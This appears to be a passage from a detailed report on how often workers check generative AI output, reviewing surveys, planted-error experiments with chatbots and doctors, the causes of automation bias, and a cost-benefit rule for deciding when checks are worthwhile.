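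### How many people say they check?

The Melbourne and KPMG researchers surveyed 48,340 people. The fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The findings about work come from the more than 32,000 respondents with jobs, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. Of these workers, 66% had relied on AI output without evaluating it.

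Later surveys also covered how workers check or revise AI output. Resume Now, which sells a CV-writing tool, found in its *AI Oversight Gap Report* that 35% of American workers rarely or only occasionally review AI output. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, found in *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) that workers used 66% of AI outputs as produced or with minor revisions. By contrast, in an Omni Calculator survey reported in Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026), nearly nine in ten engineers and engineering students said they verify AI output.

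| Survey | Respondents | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Over 32,000 workers in 47 countries, November 2024 to January 2025 | Have ever relied on AI output at work without evaluating it | 66% |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | The same workers | Verify accuracy most of the time or always | About 56% |
| Kelley and colleagues | 890 US adults, May 2025 | Check at least sometimes | 75% |
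| Kelley and colleagues | The same adults | Say in their own words that they "always" check | 13% |
| SiliconANGLE, on Coveo | US and UK adults, 2025 | Always fact-check | 42% |
| Resume Now | 1,012 employed US adults, December 2025 | Usually trust output as it is, or review it only if something seems off | 35% |
| Allwork.Space, on Omni Calculator | Over 400 US engineers and students, published February 2026 | Verify output before relying on it | Nearly 90% |
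| Epoch AI | 1,106 employed US adults, July 2026 | Share of AI outputs used unchanged or with minor edits | 66% |

The headline of TechRadar's *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem* (Cawley, 2026), published on 29 October 2026, includes the more alarming claim that barely any workers are verifying information from AI. The headline alone doesn't identify the survey, the respondents or the question, and the claim shouldn't be repeated as a finding without those details. The only figure in the table close to "barely any" is Kelley and colleagues' 13%, and most of the other people in that survey also said they check.

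### Why the figures seem to conflict

In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 66% of workers said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it: 24% had done so rarely, and 42% sometimes, often or very often. The other 34% said they had never done it. The 42% is more useful to an employer who wants to know about habits, because the 66% includes people who failed to check only once.

The researchers also asked the same workers how often they verify the accuracy of AI output before using it, and about 56% said most of the time or always. At least 22% of workers must therefore belong both to this group and to the 66% who said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it. The two answers are compatible, since a person who checks nine answers out of ten verifies most of the time but has still relied on unchecked output. Quoting only one of these figures could make the workers seem either careless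 or careful.

Resume Now's 35% combines 18% who usually trust AI output as it is with 17% who review it only when something seems off. Kelley and colleagues counted looking into suspicious results as a form of checking, and 11% of their respondents described doing it. The same person could therefore be an example of poor oversight in one survey and a checker in the other. The surveys agree more closely than their headline figures do. If we count Resume Now's 17% as people who check sometimes, 82% of its respondents check at least sometimes, which is not far from Kelley and colleagues' 75%. In the Resume Now survey, 65% review output most of the time or every time, compared with about 56% in the Melbourne and KPMG study.

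The format of the question also affects the answers. Resume Now had people choose from a list, and 40% said they review AI output every time. Kelley and colleagues let people answer in their own words, and only 13% said "always", while 28% just said that they check. A list makes it easy to pick the most responsible option. People also use "always" loosely. One respondent in the Kelley study wrote "I always check if I'm not sure" and explained that they might not bother when they know the subject well. That person might have ticked "always" on a list.

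The surveys also cover different people. Kelley and colleagues sampled the general public, of whom only 46% used generative AI for work tasks. Some respondents said they didn't check because they used it for entertainment, which is reasonable but is little evidence of how they would treat a budget. Public polls about trust also include people who don't use AI and so have no answers to check. In Quinnipiac's 2025 poll, 42% of those who never used AI tools said they could hardly ever trust AI information, compared with 7% of those who used the tools very often. A figure for the public therefore probably overstates distrust among people who use AI every day, though the poll doesn't show whether use builds trust or distrust keeps people away.

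Surveys of workers can have the same problem. In the Resume Now survey, 40% of respondents said they had used AI tools for work, and 59% said they had not, including those who planned to. Yet the answers on how often people review AI output add up to 100%, and Resume Now presents them as the habits of workers. If only the users answered, the figures come from about 400 people. If everyone answered, more than half were describing something they had never done at work. The survey's figures on AI use are also inconsistent, because 52% said AI plays some role in their working week.

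The engineers in the Omni Calculator survey are unusual because they can often check an answer quickly and conclusively by redoing the calculation by hand, and their training encourages them to do so. Someone who asks an AI tool to summarise 60 pages of customer complaints has no comparable check. The survey's sample was also small and included students, and Omni Calculator publishes online calculators, so it benefits if engineers think AI gets sums wrong.

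Some surveys that people cite as evidence of careful checking asked about attitudes. *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, August 2026) describes another Resume Now survey, in which 97% of workers said they rely on human judgment before AI, either their own or that of colleagues and managers. HRD's *Less than 1 in 5 workers trust AI without human oversight* describes a 2026 Connext Global survey of 1,000 Americans who use AI in their daily work. Only 17% said AI can run with minimal human involvement, while 70% thought reliable AI requires at least a light review by a person. An employee can believe that a person should review AI output and still send hers unread, perhaps assuming that her manager will look at it.

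Epoch AI asked workers how much they had edited AI output in ten common work tasks. Its sample is among the better ones because it came from a panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits at random by postal address. Workers reported using only 6% of outputs unchanged, making minor edits to about 60%, and heavily reworking or mostly redoing 5%.

Still, the amount of editing does not show whether workers verified the output. Suppose a paralegal asks an AI tool for a two-page summary of a lease. She compares every clause with the original, finds no errors and changes one heading. Her colleague gets a similar summary and rewrites most of it because he dislikes the style, but never opens the lease. Her summary counts as lightly edited and his as heavily revised, although only she verified the content. As with acceptance rates, a high share of lightly edited output may just mean that the tool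 was usually right. Epoch AI itself cautions that the amount of editing is not a direct measure of quality.

Epoch AI also relied on workers' own accounts and did not compare drafts with final documents, so "66% of outputs" summarizes their impressions of how they handle each task.

### What self-reports cannot show

People who say they check AI output may not be verifying it. Of Kelley and colleagues' 890 respondents, 75% said they check at least sometimes, but only 25% described comparing the results with other sources. The true share is probably higher, because the question was open-ended and many people gave short answers. Others described reading the answer through for tone and grammar, which is useful but would not reveal an invented market figure. A few compared answers from several AI tools. This can expose disagreements, but agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct, because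 the tools may have been trained on the same web pages.

People also tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are. The Melbourne and KPMG survey was anonymous, but the researchers warned that workers may still have underreported careless use to give a respectable answer. If so, the true share who have relied on unevaluated output is higher than 66%, and the share who usually verify is lower than 56%. The size of these differences is unknown because none of these surveys compared answers with records of what respondents did. Kelley and colleagues found very little earlier research on how people check AI output in everyday settings, and the main exception they name, a 2025 survey of knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, also used self-reports.

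In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 56% of workers said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, but workers can only report mistakes that somebody noticed. An employee who never checks may therefore report fewer mistakes than a careful colleague. If reported mistakes fell, it could mean that the tools had improved or that people had stopped checking. Almost a third of Coveo's respondents in 2024 were unsure whether they had encountered a hallucination, which suggests that many people know they may miss errors.

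Surveys that ask workers whether they check AI output don't measure how many errors they catch. Members of Deloitte's team in Australia could truthfully have said in a survey that they check AI output, yet their report cited books that do not exist.

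## Do people catch AI errors when they are tested?

People usually miss AI errors in tests. In the main experiments from 2025 and 2026, they let through between 58% and 80% of the wrong answers they looked at, and doctors reviewing draft letters to patients did little better than volunteers solving puzzles. Researchers planted nearly all of these errors, often at a much higher rate than a good tool would produce. The figures therefore show how people respond when they encounter an error, but an employer can't use them to predict how many errors will reach a client.

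### How often people follow a wrong answer

The most detailed evidence comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which reports three experiments and a small online repeat of the first, with 1,372 participants in all. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

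Participants could consult or ignore a chatbot running on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions chosen at random made it give either the right answer or the wrong answer that seemed obvious, with a short explanation in both cases.

The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory, a third of whom had no chatbot. Those without it solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was right, a gain of 25 percentage points, and 31.5% when it was wrong, a loss of just over 14 points (Shaw and Nave give 15). These averages include the puzzles for which people never opened the chatbot, nearly half of the total. When they did open it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so their over-reliance was about 80% and their under-reliance about 7%.

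The 80% figure overstates the harm, because the planted answer was the one people tend to give anyway. Someone who thought "10 cents", opened the chatbot and read "10 cents" counts as following the chatbot, even though it didn't change her answer. A narrower measure of over-reliance, which counts only people who were right before they saw the advice, would exclude her. Shaw and Nave could not use that measure because they did not collect initial answers.

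The accuracy figures allow a rough estimate instead. The 14-point loss is an average over all the puzzles with a wrong chatbot, but people opened the chatbot on only 53% of them. If they did as well on the rest as they would have without a chatbot, the loss on the puzzles where they consulted it was about 27 points. So in roughly a quarter of those cases, the wrong advice led someone to miss a puzzle they would otherwise have solved. In most of the others, the person would probably have been wrong anyway.

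This is still a poor result for checking, because testing the answer to a puzzle like the bat-and-ball problem takes only a few seconds of addition and requires no source or special knowledge.

Rejecting a wrong answer also doesn't guarantee finding the right one. In pooled data from Shaw and Nave's three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected the answer and got the puzzle right 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time.

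### Confidence and "I don't know"

An employee who can't tell whether an answer is right can at least say so. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how AI advice affects that choice. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in "Asterix and Obelix", and could decline to answer any of them. Some also had access to AI advice.

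In one experiment, people answered "I don't know", or the equivalent, to 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it. In another experiment, the average confidence rating rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Across the three experiments that scored accuracy, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% when no money was at stake.

These three results come from different groups of people, although they are often quoted together. In the experiment that measured confidence, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 17% without AI to 1% with it. Even without AI, fewer people declined to answer than in the other groups, and the researchers suspect that asking for a confidence rating encouraged guessing.

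The researchers chose questions that their model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, so that a fall in "I don't know" answers could not simply mean that people had learned the right answer. The model was also easy to build into the survey. In July 2026, the stronger models ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were often right on the same questions, though all three failed to identify the car that one character drives. The 9.2% therefore does not show what happens when people ask a current tool about films.

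The participants' score of 9.2% suggests that they filtered the advice very little. In the experiments that scored accuracy, everyone who received advice saw one of three stored answers to each question, chosen at random. For example, the stored answers for the animal on the pirate ship were a boar, a crocodile and a wolf, whereas the researchers' answer was a sea monster or a griffin. Under the researchers' marking scheme, only one or two of the 18 stored answers were acceptable, so a person who copied everything would have scored between 6% and 11% on average, a range that includes the participants' score.

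Shaw and Nave also found that access to AI made people more confident. In their first experiment, average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who received more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. In the third experiment, where participants rated their confidence in each answer separately, they were about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Higher confidence went with a somewhat better chance of being right, but managers may still learn less than they expect from asking employees whether they are sure of an AI-assisted answer.

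### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 485 people had access to the chatbot for all but one puzzle, and about half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the puzzle without the chatbot, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, it reduced accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right, and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. People with a time limit and a correct chatbot did much better than people with neither a time limit nor a chatbot, which helps to explain why people under deadlines use these tools.

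People followed wrong advice about as often with a time limit (72.3% of the time) as without one (74.6%), but the limit seems to have made it harder for them to find a better answer. In the pooled analysis, people under time pressure rejected a wrong answer and then solved the puzzle in only 6.2% of cases. Shaw and Nave counted puzzles that ran out of time as wrong, so some people may have been working towards a solution when time ran out.

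The third experiment, with 450 people, tested pay and feedback together. Some participants earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong AI answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed slightly more of the right ones, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones and not just more suspicious.

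| Shaw and Nave, single experiments | Solved without chatbot | Solved when chatbot was right | Solved when chatbot was wrong | Wrong answers followed when consulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 79.8% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 80.0% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 57.7% |

People who received pay and feedback did better in every condition, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. They solved 64.2% of puzzles on their own and 45.5% when the chatbot was wrong, a drop of almost 19 percentage points. The drop was 12 points for people who received neither. It may have been larger for the motivated group because they had more correct answers to lose. The experiment can't separate the effect of pay from that of feedback, because nobody received only one of them.

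Marcoccia and colleagues tested financial incentives without feedback. They paid 10 cents for a right answer, deducted 10 cents for a wrong one and paid nothing for "I don't know". In the three experiments that used this scheme, the accuracy of people with AI rose by five to seven percentage points. In the first of them, people asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.4 when no money was at stake. People with AI still said "I don't know" to only 2% to 8% of questions, compared with 21% to 41% among people who faced the same payments without AI. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does above many search results, and had much the same effect. The sums were tiny, so the experiments don't show what a threat to someone's job or reputation would do.

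### Professionals reviewing familiar work

The best-known early test with professionals is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues. In it, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did realistic business tasks, some with GPT-4 and some without. Consultants with AI worked faster and produced better results on tasks that suited the model. On one business problem, which the researchers chose because the model was likely to get it wrong, those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might well solve that problem. The study is still early evidence that a tool can improve people's work on one task and make the same people's work worse on another.

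A 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues is closer to everyday office work, because it tested people reviewing drafts. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area received 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-written reply to edit and send. Four of the replies contained errors. Epocrates reports that between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors (65% to 75%) failed to fix each error properly. All but one of the doctors sent at least one reply with an error, according to Medical Economics. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

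Seven to nine of the 20 doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty reply without any edits. Since at least 13 left each error in place, at least four must have edited the reply and still missed the error or not fully corrected it. The surveys could only suggest that a record of edits doesn't show that anyone verified the content, but this result is direct evidence of it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had just completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions as well as their usual references. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. The cases were fictitious, and about 70% of the doctors consulted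 the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician.

Doctors who received the altered suggestions scored 73.3% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. These averages appear to cover all six cases. If so, the drop in the three cases with errors was larger than the average drop.

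Every doctor in the trial could consult AI, so part of the difference between the groups may come from accurate suggestions helping one group rather than errors misleading the other. The trial can't separate these effects. It also can't show whether training reduced the damage, because all the doctors had taken the course. A 2026 follow-up used ChatGPT-5.1 to test a remedy, but it had no group with error-free suggestions, so it can't be used to update the estimate.

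*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, describes another diagnostic study that did include a baseline. In this simulation with 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below its level without AI.

Human review sometimes works well. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason is that a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, so a reader notices it. Generative AI seldom makes such mistakes. A reviewer may also be able to check the note against the recording or their memory of the conversation. Omissions are harder to find, according to the same paper.

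### Experts and novices

The clearest comparison of experts with novices comes from radiology and did not involve generative AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

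| Experience (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | Rated correctly with right suggestion | Rated correctly with wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a manager could not have seen the benefit of experience from those results alone. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of the mammograms wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists did little better than inexperienced ones, so a few years in a job may not be enough to make someone a reliable reviewer.

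*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than their seniors do. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's DBMI, reports that doctors use an AI explanation to check their own thinking, whereas laypeople are more likely to adopt it as their own view. This may be one way expertise helps. Doctors lost some of this protection when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming a judgment.

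General reasoning ability is a weaker safeguard. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong AI answers, but in the second experiment the test score made no clear difference. In both experiments, people who trusted AI more followed wrong answers more often.

None of these experiments compared how well experienced and inexperienced employees check the same AI-written office document. Based on the medical results, experienced employees would probably catch more errors, especially those that take subject knowledge to recognise, but how many more is unknown. The doctors in Biro's study were qualified for the letters they reviewed and still missed most of the errors.

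### Is it sensible to defer to a tool that is usually right?

These experiments may make reasonable people look careless. Most participants will have used chatbots before and found them right more often than not, and the best models now seldom get an easy question wrong. Following such a tool without checking each answer saves time and rarely leads to mistakes. If an experimenter then secretly makes the tool wrong half the time, participants do badly because of a habit that works well elsewhere.

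Shaw and Nave partly accept this, and say that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best policy. Their data support the point. If people respond to the chatbot as they did in the first experiment, they solve 31.5% of puzzles when it is always wrong and 71.0% when it is always right. They solve 45.8% without it, so access improves their results once the chatbot is right more than about 36% of the time. The rigged chatbot, which was right about half the time, left people slightly better off, at about 51%. With one that was right 97% of the time, they would solve about 70%.

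The choice of puzzles is also open to criticism. In *What does the CRT measure?* (2022), published before these experiments, the philosopher Neil Levy argued that poor scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test may come from rational processes. If so, a person who gives the obvious but wrong answer, with or without a chatbot, is not necessarily lazy.

The experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues show that people stopped admitting ignorance when they had access to bad advice, but not that this was unreasonable given what they knew. Marcoccia and colleagues think their design rules out sensible delegation because the tool was usually wrong. However, the participants didn't know how often it was wrong, and nobody told them after each question whether they had been right. Whether it was sensible to follow the tool depends on what they could have expected of it, and a person used to good chatbots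 could reasonably have expected it to know more about films than she did.

Shaw and Nave's third experiment is harder to explain with that objection. People who received feedback earned nothing for a wrong answer and learned after each puzzle whether they were right, so they could see that the chatbot was often wrong. They also did better without it on average, solving 64.2% of puzzles alone, while the chatbot was right only about half the time. Yet they followed 57.7% of the wrong answers they consulted. This is partly excusable, because seven puzzles gave them little time to learn how unreliable the chatbot was. But checking the answers would have been worthwhile from the start, whatever they believed about it.

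People who sensibly defer to a tool should adjust when it proves less reliable than they thought. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 American adults in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and saw it fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned 50 cents. Under the bidding rules, it was best to bid exactly what the chance was worth, so someone who expected a 90% success rate should have bid 45 cents, and someone who expected 50% should have bid 25 cents.

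People relied less on a worse tool, but the adjustment was small. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Participants had to write the request to the tool themselves, so doubts about their own skill may have lowered their bid on the better tool. But those doubts would have lowered the other bids in proportion, and the bid after five failures should then have been about 15 cents. People appear to have adjusted about half as much as the failures warranted. Average bids also did not clearly differ between tools that had failed at the easiest diagrams (23 cents) and the hardest (25 cents), so people in this experiment did not treat failure at a simple task as a special warning.

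Anthis and colleagues measured how people respond to errors they have already seen, not whether they find errors. Their results matter here because an employee who misses most errors will also underestimate how often the tool fails, and so have even less reason to check.

The other half of the objection is that experiments with planted errors are weak evidence about office work. The error rates in these experiments were unusual. In the radiology experiment, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, and in Biro's experiment 22% of the drafts contained errors. Participants also had no real client or patient to worry about. In live work, people can ignore a tool, and often do. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the replies that AI drafted for them between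 October 2023 and August 2024. Nobody measured how many errors were in the drafts they used.

However, people would not necessarily get better at finding errors if AI made fewer of them. The US health research agency AHRQ warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when AI is rarely wrong, and then miss the few errors that occur. If the same is true in offices, experiments with many planted errors overestimate how well reviewers catch errors at work. On the other hand, people may catch more errors when the consequences are real, since they probably take more care over a letter to an actual client. Yet the lawyers who filed invented citations had a great deal at stake and still missed them. The experiments do not show which effect is stronger.

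The objection therefore applies to only some of the results. It is a good reason not to use the falls in accuracy as forecasts for a workplace, because they depend on how often the researchers made the tool wrong. It also weakens the claim that people who followed wrong advice were irrational. But it doesn't explain why people lost right answers when the chatbot was wrong, or why their confidence stayed just as high. Nor does it justify the missed errors in Biro's experiment, where reviewing the drafts was the whole task. A doctor may reasonably trust a good drafting tool, but if she is the safeguard against its errors, she still has to check its drafts.

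## Why do people fail to check answers they know may be wrong?

Most people who use generative AI at work know that it makes mistakes. They skip checks because they trust the tool with the task, because the output looks finished, or because their attention drifts when errors are rare. Some check only what looks odd. Checking also often takes more time and effort than it is worth to the employee personally. The evidence on trust and appearance is mostly correlational, and the explanation based on effort rests more on theory than on data. Effort is probably still the most useful explanation for an employer, because it helps identify which checks people can reasonably drop.

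### Confidence in the tool

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs consist mainly of handling information. All of them used generative AI at work at least once a week, nearly always ChatGPT. The workers described 936 real tasks and said whether they had thought critically during each one. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the result.

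Respondents reported critical thinking in 59% of the tasks. Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with about half the odds of critical thinking, after adjustment for the other ratings, the type of task and personal characteristics. Halving the odds would lower a 60% chance of thinking critically to about 43%. In contrast, the odds were about 30% higher for each extra point of respondents' confidence in their ability to do the task, and about 36% higher for each extra point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the output.

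General trust in generative AI made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for these ratings. An employee can be wary of AI in general and still accept a grammar correction without checking it because she thinks the tool is good at grammar.

These are self-reports and correlations, and Lee and colleagues say their analysis does not establish causation. People may be more confident in AI on tasks it does well, which need less checking. Not checking may also create confidence, because people who don't look for errors rarely find them. Some respondents counted writing a careful request or adjusting the tone of an email as "critical thinking", so the 59% does not measure how often people checked AI output.

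In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online participants compare figures supposedly extracted by an AI with tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures and planted errors in them. Among the roughly 1,230 participants who had answered questions about their attitudes to AI at least a week earlier, those who viewed AI more favourably missed more of the errors. Sceptics rejected more of the correct figures but were more accurate overall. This is also a correlation, because researchers can't assign attitudes at random, but it doesn't depend on people's descriptions of their own diligence.

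### Work that looks finished

A formatted report or a working program may look as if someone has already checked it. Anthropic (2026), which develops the AI model Claude, looked for signs of this in its AI Fluency Index. It analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. In 1,209 of them Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, code or an interactive tool.

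Users in those conversations were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts, 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. Yet they had put more work into the request, and were 14.7 points more likely to clarify their goal. Because the checking behaviours are uncommon, the drops are larger in relative terms. Other figures in the index and in Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* imply that users identified missing context in about a fifth of all conversations, which makes the 5.2-point drop a relative drop of about a quarter.

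Anthropic itself points out that users may have checked outside the chat, by running the code, testing the tool or showing the draft to a colleague. An analyst who checks a market figure on a trade association's website, for example, leaves no trace of it in her conversation with Claude. This is a serious objection because most verification happens outside the chat. People are also more likely to test a document or a program there than a reply to a quick question.

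The tasks may also have differed, since a web page design contains fewer facts to check than a legal analysis. To isolate the effect of appearance, researchers would need to give people the same content in rough and polished versions and count the errors they catch. A polished appearance plausibly makes people miss errors, but the index is weak evidence that it does.

### Attention and rare errors

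Bengio and colleagues report that automation bias can arise because people overlook signs of an error or regard the machine's judgement as better than their own. A preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts the bias. Accepting an answer takes less thought than checking it, so a tired or busy employee can rely on the machine without having decided to trust it.

Complacency is a related problem, in which people pay too little attention to an automated system because it seems to be working. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not cure it. The review also found that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention. This often happens in office work, for instance when an employee reads an AI summary while answering messages.

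*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, a 1993 paper, suggests that people also monitor a system less well when its reliability is predictable. Forty people operated a flight simulation, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated system was supposed to detect malfunctions. They were much worse at noticing the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. An AI tool that performs about equally well every day may give its users little reason to become more alert.

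People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The evidence comes mainly from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, and it has proved hard to reduce, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

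One reason is that attention wanders when there is seldom anything to find. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared searches in which 10% or 50% of the displays contained a target, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. People probably also become less willing to report a target when targets are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who judged images missed fewer targets as targets became more common, but raised more false alarms. In one of its studies, they missed over half of the targets when 10% of the images contained one. Combining several people's judgements did not help there, because most individual judgements of the images with targets were wrong.

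People can miss a larger share of errors and still let fewer through if there are fewer to find. In 1,000 images, missing 7% of 500 targets leaves 35 undetected, while missing 30% of ten targets leaves three. Likewise, a better AI tool can reduce the share of errors an employee catches and still leave fewer errors in her finished work.

It is also uncertain how well these results carry over to text. A person reading a contract has no single target in mind and must understand each clause to judge it. Beck and colleagues looked for a short-term version of the effect by making the first three AI figures all right or all wrong, but this made no meaningful difference to how well people checked the next seven. However, three right answers are few compared with months of good experience, and more than half of the later figures contained errors, so the experiment did not test what happens when errors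 are rare.

### Checking only what looks suspicious

About one in ten of Kelley and colleagues' survey respondents described looking into results that seemed off. Checking only such results is a sensible way to save time if wrong answers look different from right ones, but many wrong answers look right.

| Planted error in the emissions figures (Beck and colleagues) | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A digit was wrong, so the figure was not in the table | 82% |
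| The figure was in the table, but belonged to another year or category | About 77% |
| The figure broke the rules on what counts | 31% |

The rules, shown at the bottom of every screen, required, for example, that a figure cover the whole company and be an absolute amount, not a percentage. A figure could appear in the table and still be wrong because it broke a rule, and people usually accepted such figures. They spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds), so the errors don't seem to have made them stop and think.

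Suspicion also led people to misjudge a correct answer. The AI figure in a table from the company BlackBerry was right, but to see why, people needed to know about two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% handled it correctly.

Beck and colleagues asked participants to judge every figure, so the experiment did not test selective checking directly. But if people miss a plausible error even when asked to judge the figure containing it, someone who checks only the answers that seem odd will probably do no better. The participants were not trained in emissions accounting and the results come from only a few tables, so the 31% is not a general catch rate for plausible errors.

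People who review AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, have a similar problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that participants missed small but important errors when they reviewed a long list of an agent's steps. An early assumption that spoils the result can look unremarkable in such a list.

Doctors who reviewed AI-drafted patient messages in Biro's experiment caught omissions about as often as objective errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). One might have expected omissions to be the hardest errors for a selective checker to catch, because missing text can't look suspicious. Perhaps doctors notice when something is missing because they know what a reply to a patient should contain. An employee checking an unfamiliar contract doesn't know what it should contain.

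Selective checking may become less effective as AI tools improve. If a model stops making absurd mistakes before it stops making plausible ones, the remaining errors will be the ones people are least likely to catch with a quick look.

### When a check is worth its cost

Of Lee and colleagues' 319 respondents, 44 gave lack of time as a reason for not thinking critically. Another 58 described obstacles to inspecting the answer, such as not knowing the subject well enough, a problem that regular reliance on AI may make worse. Lack of time can be a legitimate reason, because checking everything would use up much of the time that AI saves. Employees therefore have to decide which checks are worth making.

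A check pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check catches the error, *L* is the loss if the error slips through, and *c* is the cost of checking. If correcting a discovered error is itself expensive, *L* should be the loss minus the cost of the correction.

Suppose the furniture company uses an AI tool to prepare customer orders. The tool gets 5% of orders wrong, a check catches 60% of the errors, and each missed error costs £2,000. Checking an order therefore saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × £2,000 = £60. If a better model gets only 0.5% of orders wrong, the same check saves £6. If a check costs £20, it is worth doing with the old model but not with the new one.

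| Per 1,000 orders | Old model, 5% wrong | New model, 0.5% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that slip through with checking | 20 | 2 |
| Errors that slip through without checking | 50 | 5 |
| Total cost with checking | £60,000 | £24,000 |
| Total cost without checking | £100,000 | £10,000 |

The company is right to stop checking when it adopts the new model, because continued checking would cost £20,000 and prevent only £6,000 of losses. Its total cost falls from £60,000 to £10,000, and the errors that reach customers fall from 20 to five. Employees who check less as models improve may therefore be responding sensibly.

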